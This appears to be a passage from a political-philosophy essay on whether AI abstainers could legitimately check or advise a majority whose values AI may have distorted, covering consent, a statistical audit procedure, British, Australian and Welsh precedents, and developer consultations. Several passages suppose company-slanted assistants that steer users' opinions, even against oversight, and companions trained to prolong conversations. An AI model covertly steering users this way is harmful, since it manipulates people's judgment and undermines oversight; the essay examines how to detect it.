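Even a group with good judgment needs permission to check the decisions of others. In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), the legal scholar Alexander Bickel named a similar problem the "counter-majoritarian difficulty". When the US Supreme Court strikes down a law, unelected judges overrule elected representatives. John Hart Ely argued in reply that a court helps majorities rule when it keeps elections open and fair.

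Abstainers' authority would be harder to justify than that of federal judges. Elected politicians choose the judges, and the public can amend the constitution if it dislikes how judges interpret it. Nobody chooses the abstainers, who would gain their power through a private decision not to use AI. If an elected parliament appointed a small panel of abstainers for a fixed term, they would be more like judges, but the parliament might appoint abstainers who agreed with it.

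Bickel, as Ely quotes him, wanted courts to have a function that suits their particular abilities, that nobody else is likely to perform, and that doesn't relieve other institutions of their responsibility. Checking AI systems for slant fails part of this test, because auditors can do it whether or not they use AI. Only the comparison between users and non-users requires abstainers. Developers and users might also become less careful if they expected the abstainers to catch every distortion.

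Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, criticises Waldron for underestimating how complex the institutions of constitutional self-government are. A people may govern itself through courts and other bodies as well as through its legislature, so a check isn't undemocratic merely because it can stop a majority. But this supports a check by the abstainers only if the people have in some sense adopted it as part of how they govern themselves.

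### Ulysses and the mast

A majority might do this by agreeing to the check in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Jon Elster made this the model of rational self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). The ropes do not violate Ulysses' freedom, because he chose them while he could still think clearly. Similarly, a country could let the abstainers delay or block certain decisions in case AI later distorts the country's judgment.

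In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron objected to defending constitutional limits by comparing them to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. Ulysses knows in advance that the song will make him irrational, but a people that adopts a bill of rights usually disagrees about what rights require and goes on disagreeing afterwards. A later majority that changes its mind may have found better reasons. Unlike ropes, judges also have to interpret the limits they enforce, so a people bound by judges is submitting to other people's judgment.

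Both points apply to the abstainers. People in the invented country can't know whether their future approval of AI care will come from slanted assistants or from five years of good experience with the companions. If it comes from experience, the check would bind Ruth to what she believed before she learned the facts. The abstainers would also be the ones deciding when AI had distorted the majority's values. Elster later accepted, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), that constitutions often bind other people rather than those who write them. Similarly, someone who turns eighteen just before the second poll would never have agreed to the check.

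Self-binding works better with a precise trigger. Mei could have told her sister to take the companion away for a month if Mei spent more than three hours a day with it. Her sister would only need to count hours. A country could also agree to delay a decision for six months if an audit found a hidden slant in widely used assistants. The abstainers would then have less to interpret, but they would also have less power.

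### The regress of consent

A deeper problem is that the majority seems able to authorise a check on itself only when the check is unnecessary. The majority does not need the check if its values are sound, but if AI has distorted those values, it may also have distorted the majority's consent to the check.

The claim about sound values is the weaker part of this argument. A majority with sound values could sensibly prepare for a time when it might lose them, just as people install smoke alarms before there is a fire. It is harder to explain how a majority whose values are already suspect could give valid consent. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert has authority only if obeying corrects some unreliability in the people who obey without giving them very similar problems. Users who can't trust their own judgment about AI would have to use that judgment to decide whether the abstainers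 are reliable.

The same doubt applies to a refusal. If slanted assistants could lead users to accept the check, they could also lead users to reject it, and AI companies would have more reason to encourage rejection. Estlund notes that in theories of consent, threats can usually void an agreement, but nothing can void a refusal. He proposes that a refusal can be void when it would be wrong to refuse. Hall argues that this idea can't establish political authority. Even if it could, the abstainers would have to show that rejecting their check is wrong, which people can reasonably deny. Voiding the refusal also wouldn't give the abstainers a better claim than any other possible guardians.

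Ordinary democracy has a regress too. Steingrüber and Baum point out that any vote about AI's values needs rules, such as who may vote and how much each vote counts. Those rules rest on moral assumptions that someone might reasonably reject, and a vote on the rules would need rules of its own. Still, an equal vote has a better claim to be the starting point, because it doesn't require anyone to accept that another group's judgment is better than their own.

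### Four ways out of the regress

The simplest reply is to authorise the check early, before AI has influenced many people. Many countries could still do this by holding a vote now, because many of their voters have had little direct exposure to it. But early voters would know little about what AI will be like, so their consent would be less informed than consent given later, even if it is less likely to be distorted. As new voters replace them, it also becomes harder to treat the result as the people's own decision.

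Regular renewal would help with that, but it returns the decision to the majority whose judgment is in doubt. If the check expires every five years unless voters extend it, users whose assistants have turned them against oversight will let it expire just when it is most needed. If it continues unless voters repeal it, those users have to organise a repeal, but so do users who have good reasons to want the check gone. A country has to decide whether it would rather risk losing a check it needs or keeping one it doesn't. Automatic continuation does little harm if the check can only start an inquiry, but mistakenly keeping a power to block would do much more.

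It may be more promising to doubt only some of the majority's values. Daniel's assistant slanted his view of AI care, but that gives us no particular reason to distrust his belief that companies should not secretly influence people, or his wish to know if one has influenced him. He can use those values to consent to an investigation, as a patient who knows that a drug affects her memory can sensibly ask a friend to keep her diary. Steingrüber and Baum make the related point that moral uncertainty may be greater about some questions than others.

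This reply supports some checks better than others. Daniel's trustworthy values give him a reason to want hidden slants exposed, but no obvious reason to let abstainers decide how his mother should live. The separation may also fail for questions about AI itself. A company that slants its assistant in favour of companions could also slant it against auditors, and Daniel's views about oversight would then be suspect too.

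Finally, the country could require separate majorities among users and abstainers. If both groups agreed to a check, AI use alone would be less likely to explain the result. The users' consent would matter more, since they would be submitting to the check, while the abstainers would be voting to give themselves power. Under this rule, 2.5 million abstainers could block the check, but this would not harm political equality because they would only be declining extra power. If repeal also required separate majorities, however, the same 2.5 million people could keep the check in force after all 95 million users had voted to end it. The country could avoid this by requiring separate majorities only to create the check and letting an ordinary national majority repeal it, even though AI may have influenced that majority.

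## Using the abstainers only to detect a problem

If the abstainers' answers are used only to start an inquiry, nobody has to obey the abstainers, and most of the problems about authority and consent disappear. Ruth may think that abstainers know nothing about AI companions and still not mind if someone compares their answers with hers. But the comparison has to reveal real distortion often enough to justify the effort, and the people who run it will have some power.

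### A diagnostic procedure

Suppose the invented country gives the job to its statistics office, which works as follows.

1. Before the first poll, the office publishes the questions, the dates of the polls, the rule for classifying people who start or stop using AI, and the size of change that will count as an alarm.
2. It recruits 1,000 AI users and 1,000 abstainers, and puts the questions to the same people each time.
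3. It raises an alarm on any question where the gap between the two groups has changed by at least 10 points, in either direction, since the first poll.
4. Investigators examine the AI systems that people use and look for something that could have caused the change. They also look for causes that have nothing to do with AI.
5. The office publishes what they found, even if they found nothing.
6. Developers and parliament then decide in the usual way.

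The office has to fix the rules early because someone with 100 questions and five years of answers can nearly always find a striking gap somewhere. It should also include some questions where AI is unlikely to influence people's answers, such as whether shops should open on Sundays. If the gap widens on those too, the groups are probably drifting apart for some other reason.

The third step is a difference-in-differences comparison, so it can go wrong whenever the two groups would have diverged even without AI. In this design, such an error leads to an unnecessary inquiry rather than directly to a bad decision. The office could replace the abstainers with people chosen by lot to give up AI and keep the other steps the same.

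### What investigators would look for in the elderly-care case

The gap between users and abstainers on AI care grew by 20 points, twice the threshold, so the office raises an alarm.

The investigators might begin by testing what chatbots recommend. They could write 200 questions that worried sons and daughters might ask, and put them to every major model of the past five years, if the developers have kept the old versions. Suppose the models recommended a companion in 20% of their answers five years ago and in 60% now. This increase could explain why users changed their minds, but the recommendations may have changed because the companions improved. So the investigators also need facts about the quality of care, such as how many falls the companions miss and how lonely their owners are.

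Investigators can tell these explanations apart by changing the facts they give the model. For example, they can describe a companion that misses one fall in three and ask again. If the model stops recommending the companion, it is responding to evidence, as Ruth's chatbot did. If it recommends the bad companion almost as often as the good one, it would have pushed people towards AI care regardless of the evidence. Investigators can't repeat Daniel's last five years with worse companions, but they can run the same test on his writing assistant. It should suggest different things in an email about a companion with a terrible record.

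A slanted assistant matters here only if it changed people's opinions. If it did, its users' opinions should have moved further than those of other assistants' users, and mostly after the slant appeared. Qiu and colleagues looked for similar changes in trend in ChatGPT users' messages after model updates. These comparisons involve only AI users, so they don't depend on the abstainers, though people who choose a particular assistant may also differ from those who don't.

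The investigators may find both that the companions improved and that some assistants had a slant. They could report both facts, but they probably couldn't say how many of the 20 points came from each. If they discovered that the makers of Mei's companion had trained it to prolong conversations, the office could publish this without settling whether the training makes her attachment suspect.

### How many alarms would be false

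Suppose the office tracks 100 questions, and AI has distorted people's answers to 10 of them. If the test flags 80% of those 10 questions and 10% of the other 90, it raises 8 real alarms and 9 false ones. Only 47% of its alarms are then real.

If $p$ is the proportion of distorted questions, $s$ is the proportion of those that the test catches, and $f$ is the proportion of undistorted questions that it wrongly flags, then

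$$\text{proportion of alarms that are real}=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

The answer depends heavily on how common distortion is, which nobody knows. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Distorted questions out of 100 | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% | 1.6 | 9.8 | 14% |
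| 30 | 80% | 10% | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| 10, with a stricter threshold | 60% | 2% | 6 | 1.8 | 77% |

A stricter threshold makes alarms more trustworthy but misses four distorted questions instead of two. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm only starts an inquiry, a false one wastes some money and a few months of work. If an alarm could block a decision, more than half of the blocks in the first row would be mistakes.

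Searching for a mechanism removes many of the false alarms. Suppose investigators find a slanted system behind 6 of the 8 real alarms and mistakenly conclude that a slanted system caused 1 of the 9 false alarms. The office then publishes seven findings of distortion, six of them correct. It misses four of the ten distorted questions, two because no alarm went off and two because the investigators found nothing. So an inquiry that finds nothing doesn't prove that AI was harmless.

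### How much moral answers change on their own

Some false alarms will occur because people don't answer moral questions consistently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight features of each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and how much the patient used to drink.

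The researchers invited people to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order and layout to make them harder to recognise. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, these people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and less consistent when some features favoured each patient. The question about AI care is probably more like the second kind of pair, because answering it means weighing a parent's safety against her human company. Nobody was trying to persuade the participants, and the study took at most about two weeks. Keswani and colleagues think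 people may change more over longer periods.

This sounds worse for the office than it is, because random changes in opposite directions largely cancel out in a group's average. Suppose everyone's underlying view stays the same, but each person departs from it 20% of the time. Two polls will then catch her giving different answers with probability

$$2\times0.2\times0.8=0.32.$$

With 1,000 people in each group, chance typically changes the gap between the groups by about 2.5 points, and would change it by 10 points on fewer than one in 10,000 questions. With only 100 abstainers, the typical change is about 6 points, and inconsistent answers alone would set off an alarm on around 9% of undistorted questions, which is almost the false-alarm rate assumed above. A larger panel solves this problem but doesn't help if distrust of AI makes abstainers slower to accept the companions.

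Not all the changes in the kidney study looked random. About half of the participants were in groups that tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have become tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone often can't show which explanation is right, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. They think that whether an AI system should follow someone's earlier preferences, her later ones, or neither depends on why she changed. The statistics office could also ask its panel for reasons, and repeat some questions within the same poll to measure how inconsistent the answers are.

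### Declarations of incompatibility

British courts have a similar power. Under section 4 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a higher court that finds an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights can make a *declaration of incompatibility*. The declaration leaves the law in force and doesn't bind the parties to the case. Neither the government nor Parliament has a legal duty to act on it.

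According to the Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025), courts made 63 declarations between October 2000 and July 2025. Higher courts overturned 13 of them on appeal. In another 5 cases, Parliament had changed the law before the declaration. The authorities later dealt with 28 more: 16 through ordinary legislation, 11 through remedial orders (which let ministers amend a law more quickly), and 1 through "various measures". The remaining 17 were still open, but 15 dated from 2024 or 2025.

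So a finding that binds nobody can still lead to change fairly often. The 13 successful appeals also suggest that the statistics office should let developers and others challenge its findings, since even judges who have heard both sides make declarations that are overturned on appeal.

A recent case shows the difference between a declaration and a veto. A 2023 law offered conditional immunity from prosecution for crimes committed during the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland that ended in 1998. In 2024 the High Court there declared the immunity incompatible with the Convention. The court also disapplied the immunity (refused to give it effect) on the separate ground that it breached part of the Brexit agreement. Richard Ekins objected in The Spectator that disapplication exposed Parliament to an "effective veto".

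In May 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the disapplication. The press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by Martina Dillon* (2026) explains that the declarations about immunity stayed in force because the government had dropped its appeal against them after the 2024 election. In October 2025 ministers introduced a bill to replace the law, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Dillon and others v Secretary of State for Northern Ireland*. The Irish Times' *Taoiseach calls for ‘continued progress’ on NI legacy law after UK government wins case* (2026) reported that the bill was still before Parliament seven months later, delayed by amendments to protect army veterans. The declarations identified a conflict, and elected politicians have been slowly deciding what to do about it.

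The investigators would have no agreed text on what counts as undue influence, whereas judges compare a law with rights that Parliament itself put into the Human Rights Act. A declaration also carries more pressure than its wording suggests, because someone who wins one can take her case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments the UK must implement. No court could require developers to act on a finding about AI and elderly care, so they would probably do so less often than the British record suggests.

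### Democratic objections and replies

Whoever chooses the questions has power over which of the majority's opinions can come under suspicion. If the office asks about AI companions but never about policing, it will never check the majority's opinions on policing. At the false-alarm rate assumed above, adding 50 undistorted questions would produce about five more false alarms, so an interest group could keep AI companies under permanent investigation by getting more questions onto the list. The office could limit the list to 100 questions and draw them by lot from a pool to which parties, users and abstainers all contribute. Someone would still have to word the questions, however. "Leaving a parent with a machine" and "giving a parent a companion" would get different answers, and drawing lots can't settle which wording is fairer.

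The abstainers on the panel would also gain some influence if their answers could trigger an inquiry. If 100 of the 1,000 falsely switched from approval to disapproval, they would widen the gap by 10 percentage points and set off an alarm. Keeping the panel's membership secret would make this harder to organise, and investigators looking for a mechanism would still have to find something wrong.

Another objection is that an alarm casts suspicion on opinions that people hold sincerely. Ruth might read that AI may have distorted the views of people like her. In the case shown in the first row of the table, the office would raise such suspicions nine times without cause. Opponents of AI care would quote the alarm for years, whatever the inquiry concluded.

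The office could reduce the harm by first publishing the gap as an ordinary survey result and mentioning distortion only if investigators find a mechanism for it. If they do, the office should describe what was wrong with the AI system without saying which users it misled. It should also investigate whether something distorted the abstainers' views, such as the newspaper campaign in the earlier example, because a gap alone doesn't show which group's views changed for bad reasons. Ruth may still feel insulted, but Daniel has an interest in learning that his assistant was slanted, which he can't do if the office protects everyone from doubt.

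Whoever runs the inquiry gains influence as well. Investigators decide which alarms to pursue first and how much slant is too much, and a report published a week before an election could change the result. Fixed publication dates would limit their control over timing. The office could also publish its data so others could repeat the analysis, and give the search for a mechanism to a separate body that had no part in choosing the questions. None of these people need to be abstainers, so the diagnostic check gives the abstainers less power than it gives statisticians and auditors. Democracies already accept some such influence from the offices that publish unemployment figures, though those offices don't examine why citizens hold their opinions.

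Finally, people may ignore a finding that binds nobody. Britain kept its blanket ban on prisoners voting for years despite a binding international judgment against it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the ban in 2005 and a Scottish court declared it incompatible with the Convention in 2007, but the government had still not removed it by November 2010, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *Enforcing the Right to Vote* describes. A later UK Supreme Court judgment recounts that when a prisoner named Chester went to court over the delay, the lower courts held that it wasn't their role to punish the government or repeat the declaration. In November 2017 the justice secretary, David Lidington, told the House of Commons that the prohibition was still in the statute (Hansard, 2017).

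A developer that sells companions might ignore a finding for just as long. But the freedom to ignore findings also makes this check compatible with political equality, because the 53.5 million people who approve of AI care can still decide everything they could have decided without it. A duty to respond would make findings harder to ignore, but it would also give the check more power. Even without that duty, journalists, regulators and rival developers can use a published finding, and Daniel would have a reason to switch to another assistant that he didn't have before.

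### The majority's own earlier answers

The office could compare the majority's current answers with its earlier ones, which would avoid giving any living group a special role. The 25-point rise in users' support for AI care could be enough to trigger an inquiry, without treating abstainers as a reference for how other people ought to think. Everyone's earlier answers would count equally, including those of people who later became heavy users of AI.

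Surveys from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, are especially useful because hardly any respondents had used a chatbot. If support for a practice rose by one point a year for a decade and then by five points a year, the faster rise would be a reason to investigate. Old panels could also help test the parallel trends assumption, if researchers can identify which members later became users or abstainers.

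However, a comparison with the past can't separate the effect of AI from that of other events. Over the same five years, the country might have had a nursing shortage, a scandal in its care homes and a recession, any of which could have made AI care more acceptable. The abstainers lived through the same events, so their answers give at least a rough estimate of the effect of those events. With only the old surveys, we would have to assume that earlier trends would have continued.

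Old surveys also contain only the questions people thought to ask at the time. The General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, has asked since the 1970s whether it is a good idea for older people to share a home with their grown children. Someone's answer is weak evidence of whether she would leave her mother with an AI companion, which nobody could buy when the survey began. For a new practice like this one, the office would have to rely on living people or on more general questions, such as whether children have a duty to care for their parents.

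The respondents change too. A twenty-year-old in the second poll was fifteen at the first and may have used chatbots since childhood, so she has no adult opinions from before AI. As older respondents die, a growing part of the majority will have no earlier answers, and the office would be comparing young people's answers with those of older generations. Not every difference between them would be a distortion. Answers from 2020 would also make each later improvement look suspicious, as any baseline of initial preferences would.

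For questions that pollsters asked before AI use spread, changes in the majority's own answers could trigger most of the alarms without abstainers. Abstainers would be more useful at the next stage, as one of several comparisons investigators use to find out whether AI contributed to the change. For questions about new practices, the office would need abstainers, or people chosen by lot to give up AI, from the start.

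## Giving the abstainers a right to advise

An inquiry can establish that Daniel's writing assistant was slanted, but the abstainers might also have something to say about elderly care itself. Perhaps some have noticed that neighbours stop visiting once an elderly person has a companion. The statistics office would record only that 25% of abstainers approve of AI care, so this observation would never reach the developer. An advisory role would let abstainers explain their views, while the developer still decided what went into its values specification.

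### From written comments to a duty to reply

The weakest form of advice is a right to submit views. The developer would publish its draft rule on AI care and read the comments that arrived over, say, two months. It would have to accept letters and phone calls, because a strict abstainer might refuse to use a website run by a chatbot. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) notes that open comment periods on government regulations attract many people but produce little real exchange, and that agencies struggle to find the useful points in masses of repetitive text. If the developer used a language model to summarise the letters, people should still read at least a sample themselves, because the paper also notes that such summaries often underrepresent minority views.

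A standing council of, say, 24 abstainers would be more involved. They would serve for two years and have a small paid staff. The developer would have to show them drafts before they were final, along with its evidence, such as how many falls the companions miss. The council could also raise problems that nobody had asked it about. Members would have to learn how the models behave without using them, perhaps from printed transcripts. The developer would have to trust members with confidential information, and after two years of meetings with the developer's staff, members might start to think like them.

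The developer could also have a duty to reply in public with reasons. If the council reported that neighbours stop visiting, the developer would have to respond before its rule took effect. It could instruct its model to mention the risk, publish evidence that visits don't fall, or argue that a parent's safety matters more. The council would need a deadline too, because otherwise it could delay the rule indefinitely by sending new letters that each required a reply.

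### What dissent adds

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a majority benefits from hearing dissenters. If they are right, the majority can correct its mistake, and if they are wrong, it understands its own view better by working out why. Most often, he thought, each side has part of the truth. He also said that people should hear objections from someone who believes them. People who have arranged their lives around avoiding AI would probably argue the objections to AI care with more conviction than a developer's own model would if asked to list them, and the model might share the slant that the objections should expose.

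This defence doesn't require abstainers to be better judges than anyone else. Once Ruth hears that neighbours stop visiting, she can look into it herself, no matter who noticed it first.

However, Mill's argument applies to every minority, so it doesn't explain why a developer should create a council for abstainers and not for nurses. The best reason to single out abstainers is probably that a developer can get ratings, complaints and conversations from its users every day but gets almost nothing from people who don't use its products. A right to advise would partly make up for this.

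In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. Elections alone can't ensure this, in his view, because a majority can ignore everyone else, so people must also be able to contest decisions. Decision-makers must give reasons that others can challenge, and there must be a channel for objections and a forum that hears them properly. A right to send letters provides only the channel. A duty to reply adds the reasons, but the developer still judges objections to its own decision. An outside regulator could provide the forum if it had the power to reject an evasive reply and demand a better one, even if it couldn't change the decision itself.

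### Lafont on blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont is suspicious of small groups that do other people's political thinking. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she argues that citizens can't govern themselves if they must defer blindly to others, even to a random sample of fellow citizens who have studied the question. She explains in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) that you defer blindly if you have no reason to expect the other person to decide as you would after considering the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who knows nothing about fall detectors doesn't if she leaves the choice to an engineer and has reason to think the engineer shares her aims.

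Lafont adds that deference can be blind even if you chose the other person carefully. Ruth might conclude that the abstainers are independent and well informed, and let them decide about AI care. If she has no reason to think they want the same things for elderly parents as she does, she is still deferring blindly.

The abstainers could reply that they show Ruth what she would have thought without AI, so she should expect to agree with them. But even if they did show this, Lafont's standard is what Ruth would decide with the relevant information, which she got from a chatbot.

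Lafont's view fits an advisory role much better than a veto. She favours using small groups of citizens to stimulate public debate, and she thinks a majority that coerces a minority must answer the minority's concerns even if it finds them implausible. In her example, a mother is certain that her son is wrong about texting while driving, but she still owes him an explanation that takes his views seriously. She also has to risk losing the argument, as she might if they were arguing about whether he may eat a vegan diet.

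This supports a duty to reply more strongly in some cases than in others. If care homes replaced their human staff with AI companions, abstainers would have to live with the result and could demand an explanation. A rule about what a chatbot recommends to its users coerces abstainers much less.

Whether advice invites deference or discussion also depends on how the council presents it. If the council announces that three-quarters of its members reject AI care and that AI has not influenced them, users can accept or resent this, but they have little to discuss. If it instead publishes its evidence that neighbours stop visiting, along with the objections of members who disagree, users have something to examine. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, make a similar recommendation about software that summarises what a group thinks. They want people to use its output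 as a compass that suggests directions, and warn against using it to make binding decisions or justify decisions after the fact. A developer could misuse a council to justify its own decisions by quoting the council only when it agreed. This would be harder if the council published all its advice itself.

### The Australian referendum on the Voice

On 14 October 2023, Australians voted on whether to add an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice to their constitution. The Voice could have made representations to parliament and the government on matters relating to Indigenous people, but it couldn't have blocked anything. The proposal won 39.9% of the vote and lost in all six states. *Detailed analysis of the 2023 Voice to Parliament Referendum* (Biddle, Gray and colleagues, 2023) found that 87% of Australians thought it important for First Nations peoples to have a "voice/say" in matters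 that affect them, as did 76% of No voters. Since No voters made up 60.1% of the total, about 46% of all voters supported the principle but rejected the proposal.

These figures come from an Australian National University survey of 4,219 adults, carried out in the two weeks after the vote. The respondents belonged to a panel recruited by random sampling. About 75% of the invited members completed the survey, but the response rate was only about 2.8% after accounting for everyone who had declined to join the panel. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population and the actual result, but weighting can't fully correct for any difference in views between people who join survey panels and people who don't.

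The researchers also followed many of the same people through the campaign. Of those who intended in January to vote Yes, 42.0% voted No, while only 4.8% moved the other way.

Respondents rated the importance of five possible reasons for their vote. Among No voters, 66.1% called concern about dividing the country very important, and 51.6% said the same about the risk of the change. Among Yes voters, 75.8% rated better outcomes for First Nations communities as very important. The researchers had taken the five reasons from the campaigns' arguments, so the answers may partly reflect which slogans people remembered. The list also left out the objection that the Voice would be too weak, which some Indigenous opponents raised.

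Interpretations of these results differ. In ANU's *Vast majority of voters still think First Nations Australians should have a voice* (2023), Nicholas Biddle attributes the defeat more to the particular model than to the idea of recognition. But it is easy to agree that people should have a say in their own affairs, and someone who agrees may think an ordinary vote already provides it. Biddle and colleagues themselves conclude that voters were sceptical of giving some Australians rights that others lack. *Why did Australia reject the Voice?* (2024), the historian Tim Rowse's review of several books and studies, describes earlier surveys by Andrew Gunstone in which 97% of respondents favoured equal rights and opportunities as far as possible, but only 45% thought Indigenous people should be entitled to special rights such as native title.

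Others emphasise politics. According to The Conversation's *Why did the Voice referendum fail?*, support fell sharply after the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, came out against the Voice in April 2023. The Jesuit priest Frank Brennan, whose book Rowse reviews, thinks the government could have won over Dutton's party with narrower wording. He asked whether public servants would have to consider the Voice's representations before making decisions. The attorney-general answered that parliament would settle this later, which did not satisfy critics. Rowse doubts better wording would have been enough, because many conservatives opposed any collective Indigenous right in the constitution. Pearls and Irritations' *Why the Voice referendum failed*, written more than two years after the vote, blames the defeat on political misjudgement and poor preparation, and denies that it was inevitable.

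Even a body with no power to block decisions can strike people as a threat to equality. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Constitution in a Sunburnt Country* (2023), Anne Twomey reports that opponents said the Voice would create two grades of citizenship. AI users could say the same about an abstainers' council. The dispute over public servants also suggests that a duty to reply should specify in advance who must reply, to what, and by when.

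The comparison fails in important ways, however. The Voice would have advised on Indigenous people's own affairs, after other Australians had taken their land and governed them without their consent. Abstainers have suffered nothing comparable, chose their situation, and would often be advising on how other people should live. Their claim to a special body is therefore much weaker, and anyone who rejected the Voice on grounds of equality has more reason to reject theirs. On the other hand, a developer can set up a council without amending a constitution, and can abolish it if it doesn't work. Twomey also notes that compulsory voting probably raised the No vote, because people without an opinion tend to choose the status quo.

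### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a commissioner to speak for people who can't vote because they are not yet born. The commissioner advises public bodies and can review how well they consider the long-term effects of their decisions. If a review leads to a recommendation, the public body must take all reasonable steps to follow it, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of dealing with the problem. It must also publish its response. This goes further than a bare duty to reply, but the commissioner still can't block a decision. (Israel's Commission for Future Generations could hold up legislation.)

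The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, publicly opposed a planned motorway around Newport. A planning inspector recommended building it, but in June 2019 the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of its cost and the damage it would do to the environment. Howe's advice may have influenced him, or the cost alone may have been enough. The influence of advisory bodies is typically hard to measure in this way, because a government that follows their advice usually has other reasons too.

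The commissioner also depends on the government she advises, because Welsh ministers appoint her and fund her office. A developer that appointed and paid its own abstainers' council would create the same problem. An independent regulator could instead choose the members and charge the developer for the cost.

Future people have a stronger claim to such a body than abstainers do, because they will live with the consequences of today's decisions and have no vote. Abstainers can vote like everyone else. But nobody can ask future people whether the commissioner has understood them, while abstainers can say whether a council speaks for them, and many might say it doesn't.

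### Who would speak for the abstainers

Abstainers have no parliament, church or union of their own, and they disagree about AI care. Committed refusers are the most likely to found an Abstainers' League, and they may have little in common with a retired plumber who never saw any need for a chatbot.

Political theorists have studied people and organisations that speak for others without being elected. Laura Montanaro, in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, gives the examples of Oxfam, Amnesty International and the musician Bono. Under standard theories, such representation is undemocratic, however much good it does, because nobody authorised the representatives or can remove them. Montanaro looks for other ways to judge them, and *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* describes her criterion as whether the representation empowers the people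 it is for.

*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience. If the League tells a developer that it speaks for people who live without AI, it is also describing those people, and they may not recognise the description. Saward's later *Making Representations* proposes that a claim gains democratic legitimacy if the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. A regulator could apply this test by asking a random sample of abstainers once a year whether the League speaks for them. It could apply Montanaro's test by checking whether ordinary abstainers can influence what the League says.

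Both tests become harder to pass if the League also claims to speak for users. It might claim to express what Daniel would think if his assistant had never influenced him. Daniel and the other users it claims to represent would then have to accept that claim, and many would not. The League would need much less authority if it said only what it had noticed and why that worried it.

Drawing the council by lot from all abstainers would avoid giving the job to whoever organised first. Of 24 members, about 6 would probably approve of AI care, and the chance that none did would be about 0.1%. If many of those drawn declined, the committed refusers could still end up with most of the seats. Even a representative council shouldn't pretend to be unanimous. The Voice's opponents included prominent Indigenous politicians, and Twomey reports that some voters asked why they should support a proposal that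 Indigenous people disagreed about. A council that published its disagreements would lose some influence but give the developer a more accurate account of abstainers' views.

### How AI developers consult the public now

The best-known early experiment was Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements on a website called Polis and cast 38,252 votes on each other's statements. The organisers turned the most widely accepted statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the new model showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's version.

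Voting on statements doesn't require using a chatbot, so abstainers could have taken part. But the organisers recruited participants online and screened them for some familiarity with generative AI, which excluded people who had barely heard of it but not those who knew it well and refused to use it. The method also favoured statements that appealed to every large group of like-minded participants. If only 5% of participants abstain from AI, even a concern they all share can easily be left out.

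OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to rank chatbot answers to contested questions and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with what its Model Spec required. OpenAI reported broad agreement, adopted some changes where people disagreed with the document, and explained why it had postponed or rejected others. This comes fairly close to a public reply with reasons. But participants had to read and rank chatbot answers, which a strict abstainer would refuse to do.

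When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said it had sought comments from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. Experts may well notice problems that a survey would miss. Comments from earlier models are less reassuring if the worry is that AI systems and their users have come to confirm each other's values.

None of these exercises appears to have reserved places for people who don't use AI. A shortage of such people doesn't explain this, at least in the United States, where about 51% of adults never use a chatbot.

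In the invented country, the same sample would include about 50 abstainers, and the margin of error on their views would be about 12 percentage points. If the developer invited 200 abstainers and 800 users instead, the margin would fall to about 6 points. To estimate what the whole country thinks, the developer would count each abstainer's answer as 5/20 = 0.25 and each user's as 95/80 ≈ 1.19. The abstainers' answers would still count for only 5% of the total, but the developer would have four times as many of their explanations to read.

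It would also need to recruit by post and telephone, because many abstainers will never see an online invitation. The Australian researchers conducted about 1.3% of their interviews by telephone to include offline people. A survey about AI would probably need to conduct a much larger share that way.

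## Giving the abstainers power to delay or block

A developer can respond to an advisory council and still do what it had planned. A veto-like check limits that freedom. Suppose the invented country passes a law that lets developers allow their models to recommend AI care only if a national vote approves the change. With support at 53.5%, the change would pass. The law could give the abstainers one of four powers over what happens next.

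| Power | Result for AI care at 53.5% support | Who can stop the change for good |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of six months | Takes effect six months later | Nobody |
| Demand for a second vote | Takes effect if it wins again | A majority in the second vote |
| Two-thirds requirement | Fails by about 13.2 million votes | Slightly more than a third of voters |
| Absolute veto | Fails | A majority of the abstainers |

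A second vote would reverse the result only if more than 3.5 million supporters of the change had switched sides by then. Under a two-thirds rule, the present specification would stand even though only 46.5% of the country still wants it. The abstainers would trigger that rule, but AI users make up 42.75 million of the 46.5 million people who oppose the change. If all the users wanted a change, 5 million abstainers could not stop it this way.

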